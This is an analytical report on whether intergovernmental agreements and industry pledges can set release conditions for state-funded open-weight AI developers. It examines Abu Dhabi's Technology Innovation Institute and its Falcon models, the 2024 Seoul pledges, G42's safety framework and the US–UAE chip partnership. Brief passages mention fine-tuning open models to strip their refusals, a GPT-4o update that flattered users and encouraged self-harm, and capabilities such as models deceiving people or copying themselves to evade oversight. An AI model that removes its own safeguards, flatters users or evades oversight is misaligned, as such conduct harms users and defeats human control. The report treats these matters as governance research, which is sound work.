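# Intergovernmental agreements as a route to state-funded developers of open AI models

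## State-funded open models and the two routes to their developers

The governments of the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, South Korea, Singapore, China and members of the European Union pay for AI models that anyone can download and keep. Some do this through their own laboratories and others through universities or companies. Many of these governments have also signed agreements with one another about AI, some of which concern safety. One hope is that these agreements will influence the developers, because a government that has told others it will be careful with powerful models should make sure the laboratories it funds are careful too. Whether this happens depends on what the government signed and why it funded the models.

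### Why influence has to come before release

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer produces by training. Most of the best-known developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run or change the model. People often call such models "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most releases are only partly open because they leave out the training data and training code.

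Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it kept on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. The company also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users of one popular site download more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but the copies already downloaded would have kept working.

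Besides the ability to recall the model, the developer gives up control over how it is used. Companies that host their own models put filters around them, monitor for abuse and close abusers' accounts. Anyone who has the weights can switch the filters off and use the model unmonitored. They can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on new examples until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models altered for this purpose. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The same freedom also makes open weights useful. A hospital can run a model without sending its records abroad, researchers can study its inner workings, and a small country can adapt it to a language that commercial developers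 neglect.

Anyone who wants to influence the risks of a particular open-weight model must therefore do so before the weights are released. A release condition is a requirement that the developer must meet first. It can be a safety test, notice to another body, or a threshold of dangerous capability above which the weights stay private. It can also be a staged release, in which outsiders get limited access for a while and the developer can still change its plans. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced open models, calls for "concrete, testable safety criteria" in place of general principles. Few such criteria exist. According to Tse and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They argue that these thresholds should be stricter than those for models a company hosts itself, because there are no later safeguards to catch what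 the tests missed.

A sensible threshold would exempt many state-funded models. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier of capability to avoid burdening the rest, and a modest model for a national language may be far below it. The release of a harmless model on schedule is therefore no sign that an agreement failed. But the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Because published weights cross borders at once, the Singapore text calls managing their risks an "area of mutual interest",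 and this is the basic reason governments might want to agree on how to do it.

### Four kinds of developer

A state-funded developer is a model builder that a government owns, or whose model a government largely pays for. Some of these organisations have much closer ties to the state than others.

Government institutes are the state-funded developers closest to the state. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models, belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an arm of the emirate's government. The National (2023) calls the institute a "government-backed research centre". Public universities also depend on state money but usually run their own research. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, which are public universities, built the Apertus model on machines supplied by the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

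Some consortia exist because a public body funds them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes OpenEuroLLM, which brings together 20 European institutions to build fully open models with EU money. The models are meant to serve all 24 official EU languages. No single government can give orders to all 20 members.

The last kind is a private firm working under a government contract or programme. India's Sarvam AI is an example. *Sovereign AI* (2025) places it within the IndiaAI Mission, a state programme of about 1.1 billion dollars that pays for computing infrastructure while private firms develop open tools for the country's languages. Sarvam has since launched models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a firm has its own shareholders and can take other customers, so the state controls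 it mostly through the terms of the contract or subsidy.

### Through the government or through the industry

A release condition can reach such developers from abroad in two main ways. The first is an agreement between governments, which the developer's own government then applies to it through an order, a grant term or a law. The second is an industry forum, meaning a body or pledge through which AI developers agree on safety practices among themselves. In a forum, the developer makes the promise in its own name, and no ministry needs to be involved. The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced both statements by governments and a pledge by companies.

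The argument for going through the government is that it has control over an institute it owns that it lacks over a private company. It appoints the institute's leaders, pays its bills, and can tell it what to do. In Falcon's case, a government official made the decision that a release condition would govern. TIME's *Faisal Al Bannai*, a profile of the research council's secretary general, reports that the council spent millions of dollars on the models and that Al Bannai then decided to release them free of charge. He also advises the country's president on advanced technology, according to Thomson Reuters' *UAE bets big on digitisation and AI in transition from fossil fuel*, so anyone who wanted to change Falcon's release terms would know to approach him.

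Funding gives a state some leverage even over developers in which it owns no stake. *If open source is to win, it must go public* proposes that public funders make grants conditional on outside auditors getting access to the model. There is also some support from older industries in the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulating Public vs. Private Operators*, a guide for utility regulators, which allows that direct control may cost less with a public enterprise than with a private one.

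But a government can also use its control over a developer to have models released, and many governments want this. According to TIME, Al Bannai reasoned that good free models would raise the country's credibility and attract talent. An article on the institute's own website, *The UAE’s big bet on openness is paying off*, describes accessible AI as "a tool of soft power". Other governments want independence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes European governments' concern about relying on foreign models that they cannot inspect and that the vendor can withdraw. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments whose authors worked on Singapore's and Switzerland's public models, observes that many states now treat language models as strategic assets. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) goes further and recommends that publicly funded AI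 research be required to release its models, data and code. A government that holds back a model may lose the benefit it paid for, while a private developer that does so loses some sales or some reputation among programmers.

There is also evidence that states are poor at disciplining their own agencies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private bodies subject to two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The public bodies broke the rules significantly more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them for it. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that this was true of power plants, hospitals and water utilities. Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is that public bodies care less about fines and rewards than about the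 political damage from complying, and that regulators suffer politically for punishing a fellow agency.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI, because those utilities faced detailed legal standards and an established regulator, and a state-funded AI laboratory often has neither. The explanation probably applies better than the numbers do, and it gives reasons for the government route as well as against it. If public bodies respond mainly to political consequences, an agreement with a partner whose goodwill the government needs could influence them considerably, provided the partner cares about the releases and says so.

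Another difficulty is that the office that signs an agreement is seldom the one that pays for the model. A foreign or digital ministry signs, while a science ministry, a research council or a regional authority provides the funding, and the signer may have no authority over the funder. The UAE, as The Express Tribune notes in its coverage of Falcon, is a federation of seven emirates. The federal government represents the country abroad, but the research council answers to Abu Dhabi. Overlap in senior personnel probably narrows that gap. In other countries, the laboratory's director may never be told of the agreement, and the only way to find out is to look at what the developer did afterwards.

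### Treaties and political declarations

Much also depends on whether the governments' agreement is a treaty or a political declaration. A treaty creates obligations under international law, while governments endorse a political declaration without intending to take on such obligations. The two can be hard to tell apart from the text, since both may carry signatures and refer to commitments.

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts and clarifies international law, is now working on the distinction between binding and non-binding agreements. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the five draft conclusions that the Commission's Drafting Committee had reached by June. They define a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding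 effects under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on the participants' common intention. A statement in the text that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient", though other clauses, such as a procedure for settling disputes, can contradict it. If the text is silent, one looks at the other evidence as a whole, including the circumstances in which the participants adopted the text and how they behaved later. An agreement's title does not decide whether it is binding. Kenya and Somalia signed a "memorandum of understanding" on their maritime boundary, and the International Court of Justice held that it was a treaty.

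These conclusions are provisional, and the list of indicators for texts that do not say whether they are binding is still to come. The draft already bears on the problem of the wrong ministry, because it recognises that organs of government, agencies and territorial units may also enter non-binding agreements where they have the capacity to do so. A research council or an emirate could therefore sign, in its own name, a political declaration about the models it funds. The draft does not cover private entities, so a pledge among private companies is not an international agreement, binding or non-binding.

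A political declaration does not by itself give another state a legal claim, but governments may honour it to keep a partner's trust, or write it into their own law. Fife notes that non-binding agreements can also help to interpret treaties.

### When a release is the state's own act

If a state-funded laboratory published model weights in defiance of a treaty, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility could be used to judge whether the state itself had broken the treaty. Under article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct counts as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution, and breaches an obligation the state has under international law.

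Under Article 4, whatever a state's organs do in an official capacity counts as an act of the state, even if the act is commercial. An organ can be a ministry, a court or a town council. A state cannot avoid responsibility by denying that a body is an organ when it works as one in practice. A federation is also responsible for the acts of its parts. In an example from the commentary, Italy had to answer for a decree of the region of Sicily. The division between Abu Dhabi and the federal government would therefore be no defence in law, though it may matter a great deal in politics. If the research council is an organ, its decision to release Falcon was conduct of the UAE, whatever the legal status of the institute below it.

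Article 5 extends the rule to bodies that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The commentary's example is a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company uses those powers, but not for its ticket sales. Training and publishing a language model looks much more like selling tickets than policing, so Article 5, which covers what the commentary calls "a narrow category", will seldom apply to an AI developer.

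That leaves article 8, which covers anyone acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The test is strict. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice found that "heavy subsidies and other support" to the contra rebels did not make all their conduct attributable to the United States, which would have needed effective control of the particular operations. International law also presumes that state-owned companies are separate from the state. When Iran's national oil company seized property, a tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had shown that the state used its ownership to bring it about. Tribunals did attribute conduct to the state in other cases where there was such proof.

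Applying the commentary to the four kinds of developer gives roughly these results, all of them inferences:

| Developer | Likely rule | What would make a release the state's act |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Article 4 | The institute, or the body above it that takes the decision, is part of the government in law or in practice |
| Public university | Article 4 or 8 | Domestic law or practice makes the university a state organ, or a ministry instructs it to publish |
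| Publicly funded consortium | Article 8 | A state directs the release itself; a grant is too little, and the EU's own responsibility lies outside these articles |
| Private firm under contract | Article 8 | The government orders or controls the release; a subsidy is too little |

This matters only if the second condition also holds. Even if a release is clearly the state's own act, it breaches nothing if the state has made no binding promise about releases. Going against a political declaration can embarrass a government without making it liable. Some lawyers think states already have relevant duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law, including the duty to protect life, obliges states to regulate AI even while scientists disagree about how dangerous it is. If that is right, a state that did nothing might be in breach. But a general duty to regulate doesn't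 specify a test to run or a threshold to respect before publishing weights, so it would be hard to say which release had violated it.

A treaty could also make attribution much less important. When a mob storms a foreign embassy, the host state is responsible if it failed to take the required steps to protect the building, though not for the mob's own acts. An AI treaty could similarly require each state to prevent certain releases by any developer in its territory, whatever the developer's relationship to the government.

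### Four questions for each agreement

These considerations come down to four questions that one can put to any agreement, whether governments or companies made it.

1. Does it cover the developer? A country's name on a list of signatories is weak evidence. One has to know which office signed, whether that office can instruct the developer or its funder, and whether the developer made a promise of its own.

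2. Does it set a release condition? Language about safe and trustworthy AI leaves a developer free to publish anything. A condition says what must happen before the weights go out, and for which models.

3. Does anyone check? The developer may report on itself, or an outside body may test the model. Outside testing is in short supply: the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that most countries, many rich ones among them, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and it calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic".

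4. Does anything follow from a breach? For a treaty the answer may include legal responsibility. Under any kind of agreement it may be the loss of money, technology or membership that the developer or its government wants to keep, and it has to fall on someone with the power to stop the next release, since the last one is already out.

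## The Technology Innovation Institute and the 2024 Seoul pledges

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi is a good first case for these questions. It belongs to a government, publishes the weights of its Falcon models, and signed an international safety pledge in its own name in May 2024. The pledge had a deadline, so one can at least check whether the institute met it.

### Who runs the institute

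The institute is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which Abu Dhabi founded by a law of May 2020, published in the Abu Dhabi government's *The Official Gazette* (2020). The law puts the research council under the Executive Council, which acts as the emirate's cabinet. The Executive Council approves the research council's strategy, budget and organisation, receives a report from it every three months, and may change its functions or move it under another body. The Executive Council's chairman appoints the research council's board and secretary general. In 2020 the chairman was Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then Abu Dhabi's crown prince. He appointed his son Sheikh Khalid to head the board and, according to the Technology Innovation Institute's *Mohamed bin Zayed appoints ATRC's Secretary General*, made Faisal Al Bannai secretary general.

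The research council has a separate legal personality, but it is subject to the emirate's financial and staffing rules and receives money from the emirate's budget. These facts make a fairly strong case for treating the council as an organ of the state and its releases as the state's own conduct.

The law makes the research council responsible for strategies on the intellectual property that its research produces, which presumably includes decisions to give model weights away, but it sets no procedure for publishing AI models. Al Bannai made that decision for the first Falcon models, and his superiors on the Executive Council could have overruled him.

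No federal ministry has any part in this chain, but the UAE's president, now Sheikh Mohamed, is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi. As ruler, he created another body, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, to make the emirate's AI policy, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. He made Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed its chairman. Sheikh Tahnoon has also chaired G42, the other Emirati developer that signed the pledge at Seoul. The UAE's leaders could therefore have asked both signatories to comply through few intermediaries.

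### Falcon from 2023 to 2026

The first Falcon models had 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. The institute initially charged royalties for commercial use of the 40-billion-parameter model. It dropped them on 31 May 2023, citing "global demand for inclusive access to AI", and moved the model to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, change and sell software with few restrictions. AIwire's *Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 40B Spearheads Open-Source AI Movement, Removes Royalty Barriers* (2023) carried the announcement. The largest model came with a separate licence on responsible use. Such a licence gives the institute grounds to complain about misuse, but it can't stop someone who already has the weights from ignoring the terms.

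Falcon-180B was close to the frontier when it came out. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the institute's technical paper, places it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and calls it the best open model then available. Most of the later models have been much smaller. In 2024 the research council released one that could handle images and another with a new architecture. Falcon 3, released that December, could run on a laptop, according to Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute launches Falcon 3 model to enhance access to AI* (2024). The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi introduces Falcon Arabic to compete in AI race* (2025) reported the launch of an Arabic model the following May. The institute has since released the Falcon-H1 family, which includes a 34-billion-parameter model. OSAI Index's *Falcon*, an entry in a database that grades how open AI models are, lists that model under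 the institute's own Falcon LLM License, so the institute did not stay with Apache 2.0.

The newest models date from October 2026. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) describes three of them. Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, will be available through a platform called Falcon Chat. Falcon-ASR, with 1.6 billion parameters, transcribes speech in Arabic and four European languages, and Falcon OCR Arabic reads text from images and documents. The announcement does not specify a licence for any of the three or make clear whether people can download the weights.

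The research council has never promised to publish everything. Al Bannai told TIME in 2024 that the UAE could train future proprietary models for governments and companies on private data, such as hospital records. He evidently sees no obstacle in principle to keeping a model closed, though so far he has given only commercial reasons for doing so.

### Three texts from one summit

The UK and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three main texts, which people often confuse with one another.

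| | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May | 22 May | 21 May |
| Who agreed to it | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 16 AI developers |
| Emirati participation | None | The UAE government | The Technology Innovation Institute and G42 |
| Risk thresholds | None | Governments plan to identify them | Each developer sets its own |
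| Weights | No mention | No mention | Security for unreleased weights only |
| Government-owned developers | No mention | No mention | No mention |

The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) is the most general of the Seoul texts. In it, the leaders call for cooperation, support the creation of AI safety institutes, and recognise that frontier AI companies have a particular responsibility. They also "note" the developers' pledge, which is one of the weakest forms of acknowledgement in a diplomatic text. The same governments, which did not include the UAE, endorsed an annex on the science of AI safety.

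The UAE did endorse the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in which ministers acknowledge a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They name two sorts of dangerous capability: a model might help non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work on the thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this in stronger terms, as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds. The Statement itself sets no threshold,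 and a government could honour it fully by taking part in the discussions.

In a passage more relevant to Falcon, the ministers recognise their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and in promoting outside evaluations of models developed there. "Publicly available" is broad enough to include open weights, but it also describes any chatbot that the public can use over the internet. The ministers do not consider that a model cannot be recalled once its weights are published, or that a government might own the developer whose risks it is supposed to manage. They present developers as separate parties with whom governments hold a "constructive dialogue", which fits poorly with Abu Dhabi's ownership of the institute.

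The Ministerial Statement does not mention the developers' pledge, so the UAE government endorsed no text at Seoul that refers to what its own institute had promised the day before.

### What the developers promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more specific than either government text. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists eight numbered commitments (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

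The first pledge is to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. The assessment should consider foreseeable misuse. The second is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the developer reduces them, to monitor how close a model is to those thresholds, and to explain the choice of thresholds with specific examples. The third is to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds. The fourth is to set out a process to follow when a model reaches a threshold. The developer should go further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

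The fifth and sixth commitments call for continued investment in these methods and for staff with the responsibility and resources to apply them. Under the last two, developers should publish how they carry out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should also explain what part governments, academics and the public play in checking them.

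The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit, held in February 2025. This is the only part of the pledge with a deadline, and the easiest for an outsider to check.

For a developer of open-weight models, the fourth commitment is a demanding condition on release. The text doesn't define "deploy", but Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said that companies were setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", and publishing weights is plainly a release. Because users can remove safeguards once the weights are published, a developer that took the commitment seriously could count only safeguards that survive such tampering. The pledge doesn't state this. Its references to weights are about protecting unreleased ones from theft.

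The pledge also gives the developer considerable discretion, since it chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The pledge covers only frontier models, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Falcon-180B might have qualified in 2023, but an Arabic speech recogniser or a model small enough to run on a laptop does not.

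Under the pledges, developers' home governments may test models, advise on thresholds and receive information that is too sensitive to publish, but none of this is required. Thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements" to which the home government is party. The ministers had not agreed on any thresholds in May 2024, but if they had done so later, this clause could have brought them into the institute's own rules.

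### What the institute did next

The institute did not publish a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists it in its tracker *Frontier AI Safety Policies* among six signatories that have not done so. The others are 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the same six, and its text also refers to events of February 2026, a year after the deadline. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify, since METR found that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

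The institute's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said in the UK government press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that trustworthiness and safety must stay at the core of the technology. In the next sentence, she said the institute was "committed to open source its large language models". She again spoke of innovation with safety at its core in the Technology Innovation Institute's *TII to Host Inaugural Open-Source AI Summit*. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* reports that the institute works on AI safety, evaluation and deployment frameworks, and quotes Ray O Johnson, speaking as its chief executive, on research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". None of these statements gives a threshold or describes a test that a model must pass before the institute publishes it.

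In its 2023 technical paper, the institute evaluated its Falcon models mostly on common sense, question answering and code. It strongly recommended that anyone deploying them first add guardrails and test for bias and harm in the intended use. This is reasonable advice for a pretrained model, which has learned from a large amount of text but has had little training in how to behave. However, it leaves the safety work to deployers, after release. The paper came out before the Seoul pledge, so the institute was not breaking a promise. For any later frontier model, the pledge would have required the institute to do the assessment itself before release.

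*SalamahBench* (2026), an outside safety test for Arabic language models, put 8,270 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic to a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon H1R. The model refused 94.6% of them, more than either of the other two Arabic models compared. One automated judge flagged 5.6% of its answers on a strict setting that counted controversial answers as well as unsafe ones, and 4.1% on a looser setting. Another judge flagged 1.3%. Falcon H1R therefore compares well with similar models, and the institute has presumably worked on its refusals. But the test covered only the model as released, so it gives little idea of whether the model could help someone build a weapon once they had trained the refusals out of it, which is the sort of question a safety framework is meant to address.

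The best defence of the institute is that it had no frontier model to write about. A developer could reasonably decide that the promise to demonstrate responsible development of "frontier AI models" did not apply to a 7-billion-parameter model, though that is a weaker excuse for missing the deadline.

 

The institute had larger plans when it signed. Al Bannai told TIME in 2024 that he was working on a multimodal model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and such a model would have fallen within the definition. Writing a framework also might not have taken much work, since METR offers a template for developers below the frontier.

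State ownership alone does not explain the lapse, since Mistral and Inflection are private companies and missed the same deadline. Stelling and colleagues suggest that any developer might hold back because detailed commitments can create legal exposure. California, for example, can now fine large frontier developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. There is no evidence that the Institute had this concern.

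### G42 met the deadline

G42, an AI company also based in Abu Dhabi, published its AI safety framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before the French summit. Cabral (2025), in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, reports that the framework grew out of G42's pledge at Seoul and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 text on AI risk endorsed by governments including the UAE's. Developers rarely acknowledge an agreement between governments in this way, though G42 also cited its own pledge and did not describe any government instruction.

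G42's framework sets capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and leaves autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which are graded on two four-level scales, one for protection against misuse and one for the security of the weights. According to G42's summary, the lowest security level is for models with no significant security risks and "potential for open-source release". Higher levels add access controls and encryption. The security scale therefore works as a condition on release, because G42 should not publish weights that it needs to protect from theft. If the Technology Innovation Institute had adopted the same rule, it could probably have kept publishing its small models and would have had a stated reason to withhold a dangerous one.

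It is less clear who makes sure G42 applies the rule. G42 announced a governance board of its own officers, including its general counsel and its head of technology risk. It also promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report. The company's page on the framework has the framework available for download, but no transparency report.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic at 34% and OpenAI at 33%, while the median was 18%. It came second on governance. These results need some care because SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses. METR helped too. The scores also measure what developers commit to on paper, not whether they do it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised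 in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. G42 kept the dated promise that the institute broke, but its record on the undated ones is still mostly unknown.

### What the UAE government did

The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), written four months after Seoul, sets out the country's views on international AI policy. It mentions neither the Ministerial Statement nor the pledge by two of the country's best-known developers, although it lists the UAE's memberships in several international groups, including the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and the UN's advisory body on AI. Its section on safety refers to the Hiroshima group and the national Cybersecurity Council. It favours "checkpoints within AI tools" that would let governments verify compliance with ethical standards, but does not apply the idea to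 any developer.

The paper does discuss Falcon, under the heading of equity, and praises the institute for making the model open source "as a contribution to the global AI community". So the federal government's only recorded statement about the institute's releases was one of approval, with no conditions. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy* (2024), the offices of the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology and the minister of state for AI wrote the paper. One would expect these offices to follow up on a ministerial statement about AI.

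An official could also have cited domestic policy to the institute. *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by the UAE government, includes a principle of complying with existing laws and agreements on AI. However, the charter is general and makes no one responsible for raising that principle with the institute.

The government may have asked for a framework in private. The institute's parent reports to the Executive Council every quarter, and instructions in a government this small may never become public. But any such request to the institute failed, and G42 did not credit the government with prompting its own framework.

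### Whose pledge it was

One can read these events as a success for the industry route, at least up to the day of signing. The UAE was absent from the leaders' Declaration, and the institute joined the pledge a day before its government endorsed anything at Seoul. The pledge covered a state laboratory directly and included a release condition, which was missing from both government texts.

But governments helped organise the pledge, so its origins belong to both routes. According to the UK government's press release, the UK and South Korea "secured" it from the 16 companies, and Lee Jong-ho, the Korean minister, credited the companies with establishing it in collaboration with the two governments. Its deadline was the next summit between governments. It seems unlikely that a Chinese firm such as Zhipu, two Emirati developers and the main American laboratories would have agreed on the same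 text that week if states had not convened them.

The institute is part of the Abu Dhabi government, so in a sense part of the Emirati state signed the pledges. Most of the other signatories were private companies, but the government, as owner, could have enforced the institute's promise with a single instruction.

Government brokering explains why developers signed the pledges much better than it explains what happened afterwards. The foreign governments that brokered them had no authority over the institute and had already had trouble getting companies to keep voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let the UK test models before release, but three had reportedly not given the agreed access by late April 2024. As the French summit approached, the UK government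 updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page to add new signatories. Recording who had missed the deadline was left to METR and SaferAI, which can embarrass a developer but cannot withhold anything it needs.

G42 and the institute signed the same text and had the same home government, so neither the wording nor the UAE's diplomatic position can explain the difference between them. The explanation may be that they depended on different partners and funders. G42 sells to and works with foreign technology companies, and it relied on American chips that came with safeguards of their own, so it had partners who might care whether it looked responsible. The institute gives most of its models away and gets its money from Abu Dhabi, where the government had praised it for openness and had not publicly asked for anything else. With only two cases this is a conjecture,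 but it fits the idea that a state-funded developer responds to the people who pay for it or supply it, and that a pledge has little effect on the developer until one of them takes an interest in it.

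## The US–UAE AI partnership, 2024 to 2026

The Technology Innovation Institute may have missed its deadline because nobody it depended on was asking for a safety framework. But anyone in the UAE who wants to train large models does depend on the US government, because the leading AI chips are American and the United States controls their export. The two countries have been negotiating over those chips since 2024. The resulting arrangements include monitoring and a penalty that would hurt an Emirati company, both of which the Seoul texts lacked. They matter for open-weight models only if some of their terms also cover models trained on the chips.

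### Microsoft, G42 and the Chinese suppliers

In 2023 G42 was using Chinese hardware and held investments in Chinese companies. American officials worried that China would gain access to advanced American technology through Abu Dhabi. Late that year G42 announced it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its Chinese investments and moving to non-Chinese equipment. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* attributes the decision to those American concerns. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report from May 2025, also describes G42 as acting under American pressure.

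In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) notes that the UAE's national security adviser oversaw G42, so the company's choice of suppliers was close to a state decision. Microsoft probably would not have invested while G42 still relied on Chinese equipment.

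G42 gave up suppliers and investments it had chosen for itself, which is the best evidence in the Emirati case that a foreign government can change the conduct of a state-linked company. But the circumstances were favourable. The US government wanted something specific, and anyone with access to G42's data centres and accounts could check whether it had happened. G42 wanted technology that only American companies could supply, and those companies needed US government permission to supply it.

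The change was also limited to G42. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still present in the UAE in May 2025, according to the Reuters report. That February, a source had told Reuters about organised smuggling of AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE.

The investment came with an agreement about G42's future conduct. Its title, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, is misleading because it is a contract between Microsoft and G42, not an international agreement. Microsoft (2024) describes it as binding and says it was developed in close consultation with both governments. The companies committed to following American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. To enforce it, the US government would probably have to work through Microsoft or through the export licences that both companies needed.

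This document comes closer than any other in the partnership to covering how developers build and release models. Microsoft describes its purpose as the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI", which is broad enough to include a rule about publishing weights. The public descriptions mention no such rule, but they are too general to show whether one exists. Five weeks later G42 signed the Seoul pledge, and it published its safety framework the following February. G42 had good reason to do both after giving assurances to Microsoft and two governments, although it said the framework was based on the Seoul pledge and the Bletchley Declaration.

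### The May 2025 framework

The US and UAE governments agreed to the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The public text, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, has only four paragraphs. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the same wording the next day as *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025).

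In the first paragraph, the two governments jointly commit to cooperate on critical technologies and to protect them. In the second, the United States promises to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", starting with a one-gigawatt data centre within a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. This is to meet "robust US security standards and other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". The third paragraph is about making it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and the fourth gives the governments 30 days to set up a working group to monitor progress.

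The framework does not mention models. Its closest phrase, about responsible deployment, refers to infrastructure. A data centre could therefore meet every security standard in the framework while a laboratory inside it trained a dangerous model and published the weights.

G42 leads the consortium that will build the campus with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington names the partners as OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese group SoftBank, and gives a target of 200 megawatts for 2026.

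The White House described commitments that are not in the four paragraphs of the published text. According to KSL, it announced that the UAE would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It also announced that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. The governments either agreed on a longer document or reached further understandings that they did not publish, so the public text is an incomplete record of the deal.

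The White House and the Commerce Department also did not mention greater access to chips, which was what the UAE most wanted, though sources told Reuters that the country might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

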